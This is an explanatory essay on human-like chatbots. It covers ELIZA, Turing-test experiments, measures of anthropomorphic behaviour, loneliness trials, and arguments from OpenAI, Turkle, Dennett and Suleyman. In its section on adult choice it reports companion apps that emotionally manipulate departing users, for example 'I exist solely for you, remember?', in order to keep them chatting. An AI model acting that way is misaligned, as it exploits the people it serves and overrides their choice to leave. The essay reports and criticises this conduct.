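# Human-like chatbots: commercial incentives and psychological harm

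## What makes a chatbot seem human, and what harm is feared

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Its developers decide how much it resembles a person by choosing whether it has a name and a voice, whether it remembers earlier conversations, how friendly it sounds and what it claims about itself. Human-likeness is the degree of that resemblance, and "anthropomorphic design" is the deliberate use of traits that increase it. Many people like these traits, but critics fear that they leave some users dependent, misled or distressed. This worry began about sixty years ago with a very simple program.

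### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the program ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the whole mechanism in *ELIZA*, hoping that readers who saw how it worked would stop being impressed. The program scanned each typed sentence for keywords and gave priority to higher-ranked ones. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence into pieces and rules for building a reply from those pieces.

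ELIZA could answer "It seems that you hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you". One template matched any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". This split the sentence into four pieces, and the matching rule inserted the third, "hate", into a stock phrase. The program would have handled any other words between "you" and "me" the same way, since nothing in it represented what hating is. If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed a generic remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

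ELIZA's best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's words back as questions. In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". She adds that he says she is depressed much of the time, and the program prints that it is sorry to hear she is depressed. When she mentions her mother, it prints a request to hear more about her family. The conversation reads smoothly, but Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, compared it with drafts in the MIT archives and concluded that someone had tidied it before publication.

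Weizenbaum had a good explanation for why such a simple trick worked. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. The patient supplies the intelligence, and so keeps a "sense of being heard and understood". Newcomers to DOCTOR were also instructed to imagine a problem and pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, as Weizenbaum (1967) reported in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*.

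Pretence may not fully explain how users reacted to ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write the program and knew what it was. She asked to try it, but after typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, other users still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained that the program understood nothing. Later writers gave the name "ELIZA effect" to this tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than the program warrants. These reactions turned Weizenbaum into a moral critic of his own field.

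These are anecdotes, and the most famous one is ambiguous, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without believing that the diary understands them. The story does show that someone can know she is typing to a machine and still treat the conversation as private.

### Passing, seeming to feel, and being warm

People who discuss human-like chatbots often conflate three things that can occur separately. Some invented replies to a user who writes that work went badly today can illustrate the differences.

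A chatbot might answer, "ugh same, my manager kept us till 7 and i missed my bus". This reply helps the chatbot pass as human, meaning that someone who hasn't been told it is a machine, or doesn't believe it, takes it for a person. Another chatbot might answer, "I'm an AI, and I've been worrying about you since this morning." This chatbot is unlikely to be mistaken for a human, but its reply suggests an inner life. Perceived consciousness is how conscious a system seems to its users, whether or not it is conscious. A third might answer, "That sounds draining. Do you want to talk it through, or think about something else for a while?" This reply shows warmth, a manner from which users infer friendliness and good intent, without a false biography or a claim to have feelings.

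The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can leave the others in place. A label reading "this is an AI" corrects the belief that the chatbot is a person, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from saying it has been worrying about the user since morning.

### The Turing test

Passing as human is the easiest of the three to measure, and researchers have a standard test for it. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, and each tries to persuade the interrogator that it is the human. Turing's criterion was whether interrogators would misidentify the witnesses as often as they do when a man and a woman play a similar game. People often use a pass mark based on his remark about five minutes and 70%, but *Who are you?*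 (2026) points out that this remark was a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the final report of an experiment first described in 2025. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. In each round, the interrogator chatted with the human witness and a language model on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person.

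Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts, which are instructions a model receives before the conversation begins. With the bare prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background such as recent news. The persona prompt added the character of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and a fixed 15 minutes, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

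| Machine witness | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, bare prompt | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, bare prompt | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, bare prompt | 21% | not tested |

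When GPT-4.5 was given the persona prompt, interrogators chose it over a real person as the human almost three times in four, much more often than the 50% expected from guessing. ELIZA's low score shows that they were paying enough attention to catch a weak machine.

The gap between the two prompts is the most useful result here. The same model went from 36% to 73% when its prompt included instructions about character, so whether a chatbot passes depends heavily on whether someone wants it to.

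The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they cited linguistic style more than anything else. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Friendliness can therefore make a chatbot seem less human, which is another reason to distinguish warmth from passing as human.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out for themselves how to do it. A later experiment by Segersven and Henttonen (2026), reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, weakens that point. They ran a three-party test in Finnish and had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role prompt from a description of the game. They expected Finnish judges to identify the chatbot, but of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right,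 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on language, typically treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, were wrong more often than right. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference, but it does show that the judges could not do so easily.

Passing as human was harder by voice, at least until recently. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, played recorded conversations to 397 people and asked whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. Listeners judged nine speech systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The content of the machines' speech was close to human level, but mechanical rhythm, weak stress, and the absence of "um", hedges and breathing gave them away. The judgments date from September 2025 or earlier and concern systems such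 as GPT-4o, so current voice systems may be more convincing.

### Counting the cues

A Turing test measures whether a chatbot seems human overall, but designers and regulators also need to know which cues contribute to that impression. The usual list includes speaking in the first person, having a name and a voice, remembering the user, claiming feelings, and self-disclosure, which means volunteering details about one's own life.

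*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) made part of this list countable by defining fourteen behaviours that can appear in the content of a text reply. The fourteen exclude voice, names and memory.

| Category | Behaviours counted |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | sentience, personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns |
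| Claims to internal states | desires, emotions, agency |
| Claims to a body | physical form, movement, sensory input |
| Relationship-building | empathy, validation, relatability, explicit mention of a friendship or romance with the user |

The counting is automatic. One language model plays a user who wants something, such as help with social anxiety or a plan for a trip, and talks with the chatbot under test for five turns. Three other models then check each of the chatbot's messages for each behaviour, which counts as present when two of the three agree. Pronouns are simply tallied. Each chatbot goes through 960 conversations, or 4,800 messages.

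Ibrahim and colleagues tested four systems from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, and found that their human-like behaviours were much alike. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every system's messages. Validation means affirming the user's opinions, feelings and experiences as legitimate. Claims to have a body were much rarer, but one chatbot told a user who was anxious about parties, "For me, I've found it helpful to take some deep breaths".

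Chatbots showed the most human-like behaviour in friendship and life-coaching conversations. For nine of the fourteen behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, and when a chatbot showed any one of the behaviours, others became more likely in the next message. A test that looks only at single replies would therefore miss much of this behaviour.

To test whether these counts track what users perceive, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini prompted to show either many of the behaviours or few. The first group rated the chatbot 4 out of 5 for human-likeness, and the second rated it 3.25. The behaviours taken together therefore change perception. But the two versions differed in all four categories at once, so the comparison doesn't show which behaviours caused the difference. A designer who wants to remove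 the risky behaviours and keep the pleasant ones needs to know this.

### Where a chatbot's manner comes from

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. At that stage it can continue a quarrel, a love letter or a tax form, but it has no consistent manner. Developers give it one in post-training, first by showing it examples of good replies and then by refining it with preference ratings. A rater sees two replies to the same message and marks the better one. A second model learns from many such comparisons to predict what raters will prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well on those predictions. If raters tend to favour reassuring replies, the chatbot becomes more reassuring without anyone having to write a rule for it.

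Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that their four systems looked so similar because developers use common post-training methods to remove references to a childhood or a family and strengthen friendly, relationship-building behaviour, but their study did not test this.

After releasing a chatbot, a company can keep tuning it with A/B tests. It might randomly assign users to a version that ends each reply with a question or one that doesn't, then compare how many people in each group come back the next day. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups can be attributed to the question. Return rates don't show whether coming back was good for users, and companies that measure success by engagement (how often and how long people use a product) may have little reason to find out.

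### The harms

Emotional dependence means continuing to need or seek a chatbot's company in a way that crowds out other parts of life or causes distress when the user is separated from it. Fondness or heavy use alone doesn't qualify. Ibrahim and colleagues name expressions of empathy and attachment as chatbot behaviours that may encourage dependence, but only trials can settle whether they do.

In this debate, deception means leading users to a false belief about what they are talking to. A user who thinks the chatbot is a person is clearly deceived. People disagree about a user who knows it is a machine but believes, because it says so, that it misses her. Jones and Bergen expect the worst harms where people do not know they are talking to an AI. That seems right for fraud but doubtful for attachment, since ELIZA's users became emotionally involved with it even though they knew it was a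 program.

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly against the evidence, and a chatbot reinforces it by affirming it or building on it. Weizenbaum wrote of "delusional thinking" in ELIZA's users, but he meant an ordinary illusion of being understood. The current fear is that chatbots will reinforce the delusions of people who are losing touch with reality. Validation is an obvious way this could happen, because a chatbot that habitually treats a user's opinions as legitimate may do the same for the belief that the neighbours are sending coded messages.

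Displacement of human contact happens when time with a chatbot replaces time with people. Unlike dependence, it can happen without distress. It is also hard to show, because that requires knowing what the user would otherwise have done. An hour with a chatbot might replace dinner with a friend or an hour of television.

Defenders of human-like chatbots argue that the comfort and ease they bring are real benefits, and that adults should be free to choose them knowingly. Opponents argue that a chatbot should not present itself as a person, because doing so is false and exploits a reflex that users cannot turn off at will. Others would compromise by keeping the warm manner but removing every claim to an inner life.

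## The case for human-like chatbots

People who defend human-like chatbots argue that conversation makes computers usable by people who find them difficult, that artificial company helps some lonely people, that a cold reply can be inadequate for someone in distress, and that adults should be free to choose the relationships they want. Few of these defenders want software to fool anyone. The four arguments are independent, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

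### Conversation as an interface

People have to learn the commands and menus of most software before they can use it. Almost everyone already knows how to hold a conversation, so someone who has never written a spreadsheet formula can ask a chatbot "which month did I spend most on food?", then complain that the answer makes no sense and get a better one.

Human-like wording can help too. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that familiar words like "think" and "remember" help less technical people make sense of what is happening. If a chatbot says "I don't remember our last conversation", the user knows she has to explain her problem again. Many people would not understand a more precise statement about context windows.

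This is a good argument for chatbots using ordinary language, but it doesn't justify much more than that. A chatbot can help someone sort out her spending without claiming to have had a childhood or to miss her. Several of the behaviours that Ibrahim and colleagues counted, such as claims to have a body or a family, don't make a chatbot easier to use.

### Company for lonely people

Companion chatbots are chatbots sold or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika is among the best known. According to *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), Replika's chief executive and her investors told the researchers that people use the app because they are lonely and that it makes them less lonely. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a broader version of this argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He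 said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about fifteen. He thought that physical company was better but that many people couldn't get it, and he expected the stigma around AI companions to fade.

A shortage of friends doesn't show that a chatbot can make up for it, and the people who run these companies have products to sell. In April 2023, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether chatbots reduce loneliness. They randomly assigned people recruited online to spend 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the same chatbot after the researchers told them it was a person. Everyone answered three questions about loneliness before and after, which gave a score on a 100-point scale.

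| Activity for 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented as AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot, believed to be a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell reliably in all three chatting groups. The small fall among YouTube viewers could have been due to chance, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The benefits of chatting were modest, between 0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread). People who knew they were talking to an AI chatbot also felt less lonely than they had predicted, which suggests that some people who would benefit never try one.

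De Freitas and colleagues describe the chatbot as on a par with a human partner, but groups of around 50 are too small to establish that. They also excluded about half of the original 601 participants for failing a comprehension question, although the results were similar with them included. The most useful result for defenders is that the relief didn't require deception, since people who knew they were talking to AI felt it too.

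A second experiment, in April 2024, lasted a week. The researchers built a caring, friendly companion on GPT-4 that kept notes on each user from day to day. Among the 314 people who completed all seven daily chats, the average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, or by 0.20 standard deviations. The drop was largest on the first day and then held roughly steady. A control group of 362 people just reported their loneliness once a day.

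The relief did not build up over the week. Loneliness fell at least as fast in the control group as among the chatbot users, so the day-to-day decline can't be attributed to the chatbot. The control group spent under two minutes a day on the study and the chatbot users about twenty, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot relieves loneliness better than other ways of spending that time. In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas himself called the relief "acute rather than durable". The experiment followed participants for only seven days, though people may use such a product for years.

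The results of a two-week trial were less favourable. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities: texting another first-year student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive chatbot named Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Students who chatted with Sam fared no better than those who kept a journal. On day 15, only the students who had texted a person were less lonely than at the start, by about nine percent, according to 404 Media.

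These results can be reconciled because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a chat, while Li and her colleagues measured it after two weeks. Sam's users did report less negative mood after a chat than the journal writers did after an entry. A chatbot may therefore make someone feel better for a short time without making them less lonely in general.

Li suspects that students gained from giving support as well as receiving it. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. De Freitas notes that the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier sessions. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, adds that students have plenty of people around them, so chatbot companions might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults.

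The best remaining version of the loneliness argument is that chatbots help the loneliest people most. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a summary of the work by De Freitas and colleagues, reports this result. It is encouraging, but people with very high loneliness scores have more room to improve, and they tend to score somewhat lower when tested again, whatever they do in between.

Evidence from people who already use companions is harder to interpret, because they chose to use them. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's app-store reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and that Replika reviewers who mentioned it gave higher ratings. But people who found the app useless may have deleted it without leaving a review. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users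 of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. People with fewer close contacts were also more likely to want companionship from it. Because the survey was taken at a single moment, it can't show whether loneliness led people to the chatbot or the chatbot lowered their well-being.

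### Cold replies to people in distress

People in distress confide in chatbots, whether or not the chatbots were designed for it. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Defenders of human-like chatbots argue that a correct but impersonal reply could feel like another rejection to someone in distress, who may then not confide in anyone else.

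In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4 but with different prompts. "Jessie" was caring and friendly. The second was a general assistant told to be formal, concise and impersonal, and the third could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points among Jessie's users and by 2.1 among the assistant's users, and hadn't reliably changed in the third group. Jessie's users gave it 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, while the assistant scored 25. Statistical analysis suggested that feeling heard explained more of the difference in loneliness than how well the chatbot handled the conversation.

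The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 713 people, asking about loneliness only afterwards, to check whether asking beforehand had influenced the answers. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among Jessie's users and 36.9 among users of the very limited chatbot.

So a chatbot's manner matters even when the underlying model is the same. But the participants weren't in crisis, and the assistant was colder than most commercial chatbots because its instructions ruled out personal interaction. Jessie also had a human name, and its users saw "Jessie is writing" while the assistant's users saw a notice that it was processing their request. The experiment therefore supports a caring presentation as a whole, but it doesn't show that a chatbot has to claim feelings of its own to make people feel heard.

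The most serious evidence for the argument comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. De Freitas reports that 30 of them wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. If even a few were right, the benefit is very large. But the survey had no comparison group and could not include students who had stopped using the app or come to harm.

A warm manner also doesn't make a reply competent. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to users who described depression, anxiety or thoughts of self-harm. A chatbot could make a suicidal person feel heard and still fail to direct her to help.

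### What users value

Users' own accounts complicate the case, because some of what they like about chatbots isn't human-like. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 people and interviewed 30, all of whom had used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week for at least a month. They valued emotional resonance and personalised replies, but also constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance, which human friends can't offer.

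People didn't always use chatbots as they were marketed. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. Many were attached to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience, a tension that Manoli and colleagues call "bounded personhood". This supports the defenders' claim that people can feel affection for a chatbot without being mistaken about what it is. But the researchers recruited heavy users, partly through social media groups devoted to these chatbots, so the sample probably included few people who had tried a companion and disliked it.

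Critics can also use these interviews to argue that designers could keep some of what users value while making chatbots less like people, since a chatbot can be patient and available at 3 a.m. without claiming to have feelings. It is unclear how much of that value users would lose. In a study that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Replika's more personal design may explain part of that difference, but the people who choose Replika may also differ from those who choose ChatGPT.

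### Adults choosing for themselves

The argument from choice applies even if companion chatbots aren't good for people. Adults are allowed to gamble, drink and stay in disappointing marriages, and most people think a company needs a strong reason to overrule adults' decisions about their private lives. If a few users are at risk, the company should protect them and leave everyone else alone.

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems that had led it to restrict ChatGPT, and could now relax most of the restrictions. Neowin's *Sam Altman says adult erotica conversation support coming soon to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that ChatGPT should respond "in a very human-like way" or act like a friend, "but only if you want it". He also promised erotica for verified adults from December, under the principle "treat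 adult users like adults". NDTV reports that when a user complained that ChatGPT had become a "compliance bot", Altman replied that almost everyone could use it freely without ill effects, and that the danger was to a very small share of users in fragile mental states.

Critics objected within a day. The businessman Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and said nobody yet knew how addictive these systems could be. Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to age limits on R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Two months earlier, he had said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar", the sort of feature that could raise growth or revenue at the expense of its long-term goals.

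OpenAI kept the part of the promise about how ChatGPT talks. In November 2025, it made ChatGPT more conversational and added presets including "Friendly", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). In December, it let users turn warmth, enthusiasm and emoji up or down. When it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, OpenAI wrote that users' preference for that model's warmth had shaped its successors.

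OpenAI delayed the erotica from December to early 2026, then shelved it indefinitely in March, saying that it first wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that advisers had warned of unhealthy attachments and that investors saw too little profit for the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages also got about one in ten wrong in internal tests. The argument depends on accurate age estimates, since a company can't give adults a choice that it withholds from children unless it can tell them apart. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

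For younger users, however, OpenAI made ChatGPT less human-like. In August 2026, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens and began automatically assigning that version to anyone it estimates to be under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers get the same restrictions.

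Some users resent the suggestion that they need protecting. "We aren't confused about the nature of these relationships", wrote one, who signed as Starling, in reply to Jang's essay. Starling argued that OpenAI should either accept that its models can take part in meaningful relationships, or admit that they are only mathematics and let them run. The second half of this argument is weak, because a chatbot's words can do harm even if it is only mathematics, and OpenAI's training already shapes the manner that Starling likes. Not all such users share Starling's view of what they are talking to. Another reply told OpenAI that its job was to help "that mind" by staying out of the way, so its writer believes that the chatbot has a mind.

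Even a user who understands what she is talking to may not be choosing freely if the product pressures her to stay. De Freitas and colleagues audited companion apps and found five that used emotional manipulation when people tried to say goodbye. One chatbot replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?", and another described grabbing the user's wrist to stop him leaving. In an experiment with members of the general public, such replies kept people chatting longer. Altman's comparison with R-rated films fails here because a film doesn't try to persuade departing viewers to stay. People who defend companion chatbots by appealing to adult choice should want these replies removed as much as critics do.

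## The case against chatbots that present themselves as persons

Critics of human-like chatbots reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Some are concerned about the effects on users, others about the effects on public trust, and one of the best-known critics worries mainly that people will start campaigning for machine rights. These arguments are independent, so a reader can reject one and still accept another.

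### Restraint and public trust

By 1976, Weizenbaum had concluded from his work on ELIZA that builders have a duty to the public to show restraint, and that being able to make a machine play a human role is not a good enough reason to do it. According to Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People*, he opposed letting machines make decisions that humans should make. The argument for restraint doesn't depend on proof that users come to harm, but it gives little guidance on details such as whether a chatbot may have a name.

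Dennett (2023), a philosopher of mind, argued in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* that the law should treat AI systems that pass as human like forged money, and ban both making them and passing them on. Forged banknotes harm even people who never accept one, because once they circulate, everyone has to check their money. In the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, Dennett expects enormous damage to human trust even if people learn to expose the fakes. He feared most for democracy, which depends on the informed consent of voters. Systems that exploit people's anxieties could talk them into beliefs that make them easier to manipulate later, or distract them until they stop paying attention.

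Daniel Dennett proposed a digital watermark, like the pattern that protects most currencies from copying, and "horrific penalties" for anyone who disables it. A watermark suits images and recordings better than text, which anyone can reword. The danger that people will mistake a chatbot for a person is real, given how often interrogators in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human. But the argument doesn't cover a companion chatbot that openly says it is an AI, because it isn't passing as a human.

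Some readers of Daily Nous thought that Dennett's own philosophy undermined his argument. He had long argued that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that taking the "intentional stance", or treating it as if it had them, helps to predict its behaviour. These readers asked why a chatbot should count as counterfeit if it is useful to treat it as a real person. Others rightly replied that Dennett's test was for beliefs, and that he never held that everything with beliefs is a person. A chess program might "want" to protect its queen without being a person. Whether a machine has beliefs also doesn't settle whether a company may pass it off as human.

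### Deception without disguise

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, believes that a chatbot can deceive even people who know it is a machine. People readily infer a mind behind fluent speech, even when the chatbot is labeled as a machine. Replika told Reuters that it heard almost every day from users who believed their companion was sentient. Public Citizen argues that companies know about this tendency and encourage it, because users who like and trust a chatbot are easier to influence.

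The paper objects to traits such as the use of "I", "me", and "um", opinions, emotions, personal anecdotes, human-sounding voices, faces, and chat boxes that look like the ones people use to text each other. It points out that companies could remove all of these. They already pay contractors to reduce the abusive text their models produce, so they could also pay to reduce false claims of emotion.

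Critics who treat human-likeness as deceptive design can object to it without a theory of consciousness. But they do need evidence that particular traits mislead people, and some traits matter more than others. Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?*, discuss official guidance in England that learning chatbots should not refer to themselves as "I". They describe a study of adults in which using "I" rather than "The system" made no difference to how human or trustworthy a chatbot seemed, but adding a voice made it seem more human. If children react similarly, which the study didn't test, regulators should worry more about voices than pronouns.

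### Dignity and pretend empathy

Some critics object even when a chatbot causes no distress or financial loss. Van der Rijt and colleagues base their objection on dignity and self-respect. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) also appeals to dignity, which it defines as treating users as autonomous individuals with moral standing. It argues that people who respect each other expect recognition in return, which a chatbot can't give, so designers should not push users into treating one as a real moral partner. It proposes "respectful empathy" instead, meaning support that doesn't pretend to come from a human. Focus groups in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) similarly held that respect for users' dignity rules out tricking them into treating a robot's behaviour as human.

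One difficulty with this argument is that people lose no dignity by crying over characters in novels, who can't respect them either. The argument is strongest when a chatbot pressures its users, as when a companion app tells a departing user that it exists solely for him. It is weaker when users are fond of a chatbot but deny that it is sentient, as many of those interviewed by Manoli and colleagues did.

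Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, has studied people's attachments to machines for decades. In October 2026, she told Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, that the first person was "the original sin of chatbots", because there is no "I" there. She said someone can have a wonderful conversation with ChatGPT, but afterwards "it doesn't care if you cook pasta or kill yourself". The study of pronouns suggests that banning "I" would do little to change users' impressions. But Turkle's deeper complaint, that nobody behind the words cares, would still apply to a chatbot that called itself "the system".

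Turkle fears that people will come to think "pretend empathy is empathy enough". In *Artificial Intimacy*, a Children and Screens podcast, she says that constantly supportive chatbots make real relationships harder, since those require people to deal with conflict and other points of view. She also rejects the idea of using chatbots to practise for difficult conversations. MIT News' *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn’t Get to Say ‘I’ or ‘Me’* quotes her as saying that in "the warm soup of total acceptance", talking to the chatbot becomes the endgame.

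Her strongest warnings concern children. She believes that children build an inner life by taking in the people around them, and that a chatbot gives them "nothing to bring inside" (MIT News, *Getting too close to an AI chatbot?*). The theory is plausible, but there is little evidence to test it. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, call the data scarce and note that children have formed relationships with stuffed animals and media characters for generations, but that AI products can respond. Caution is still easier to justify for children than for adults, who are better able to weigh the risk.

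### Seemingly conscious AI

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, is an unusual critic because he sells chatbots. He previously worked on Pi, a chatbot made by Inflection. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025) uses "seemingly conscious AI" to mean AI that shows the outward signs of consciousness so convincingly that its claims to be conscious are as believable as a human's. He sees no evidence that current models are conscious, and thinks the illusion is what will matter in the near term.

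He lists eight ingredients, two of which, fluent language and an empathetic personality, already existed when he wrote. Memory lets a chatbot refer back to earlier conversations, so users feel they are talking to the same person each time. It also lets the chatbot stay consistent about its stated likes and dislikes, which makes a claim to have experiences more believable. Memory and claimed experience together suggest a sense of self. The other three ingredients are motivation that seems to come from within, such as curiosity; the ability to set goals and plan; and the autonomy to use tools without frequent approval.

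Suleyman thinks none of this needs a scientific breakthrough. A developer can pay for access to an existing large model, describe a character in plain English, and add memory and tools with ordinary code. In August 2025, he expected the less mature parts to be ready within two or three years. After that, anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits could build such a system, and copies would spread widely.

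Suleyman insists that seemingly conscious AI will appear only if someone deliberately engineers it. Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, is less sure. She says developers may add natural language, memory and empathy because each is useful, and create the illusion of consciousness by combining them. Her account is more convincing, since Suleyman also regards these capabilities as desirable if developers handle them carefully.

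A chatbot can create the illusion of consciousness without claiming to be conscious. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick discusses an exchange that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in essays published in May 2026. Dawkins asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, what it was like to be Claude. It replied that it didn't know whether it had an inner life, but that the conversation had felt "genuinely engaging". After showing it a novel he was writing, Dawkins told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Dawkins follows the philosophical literature on consciousness, so ignorance of the subject can't explain his reaction.

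Suleyman mentions unhealthy attachment and psychosis, but he worries most about the political effects. Societies link rights to consciousness, so he expects people who believe their chatbot suffers to campaign for its welfare, legal rights and even citizenship. Opponents will struggle to refute them, because nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly and theories of consciousness conflict. He thinks the dispute will divide societies further and distract them from the wellbeing of humans and animals. He calls research on "model welfare", which considers whether AI systems deserve moral concern, "premature, and frankly dangerous".

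The essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* argues that a chatbot should present itself only as an AI and never claim to suffer, to have feelings such as guilt or jealousy, or to want a life independent of people. It says companies shouldn't encourage the idea that their systems are conscious. It also suggests that developers might build in moments that break the illusion and remind users of the system's limits, perhaps as a legal requirement.

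Suleyman still wants AI to have "personality without personhood", and says he is fixated on building the most supportive AI companion imaginable. This keeps his remedy from fully solving the problem he describes. If memory, personality and planning create much of the illusion, removing claims of feeling deals with only part of it. And if anyone with a laptop can build a seemingly conscious AI, an agreement among large companies can reduce how many people encounter one but can't stop people from building them.

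### Rewriting a reply

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to make chatbots' replies less human-like, drawn from 20 earlier papers and from rewrites by 350 people. One of its example replies is "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" An editor might remove the first-person pronoun, the claim to understand, and the question about the user, which would leave nothing of the reply. A less human-like chatbot therefore needs something else to offer.

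Suppose a user writes that a friend has just cancelled on her for the third time. The left column shows the kind of reply a companion chatbot might give, and the right column shows a possible rewrite.

| Human-like reply | What it implies | Less human-like reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh no, I'm so sorry!" | an emotion | "Three cancellations in a row would disappoint most people." |
| "My best friend did that to me once, so I totally get it." | a personal history | (removed) |
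| "I think she's being selfish." | a personal opinion | "She may have lost interest, but she may also be ill, overworked or short of money." |
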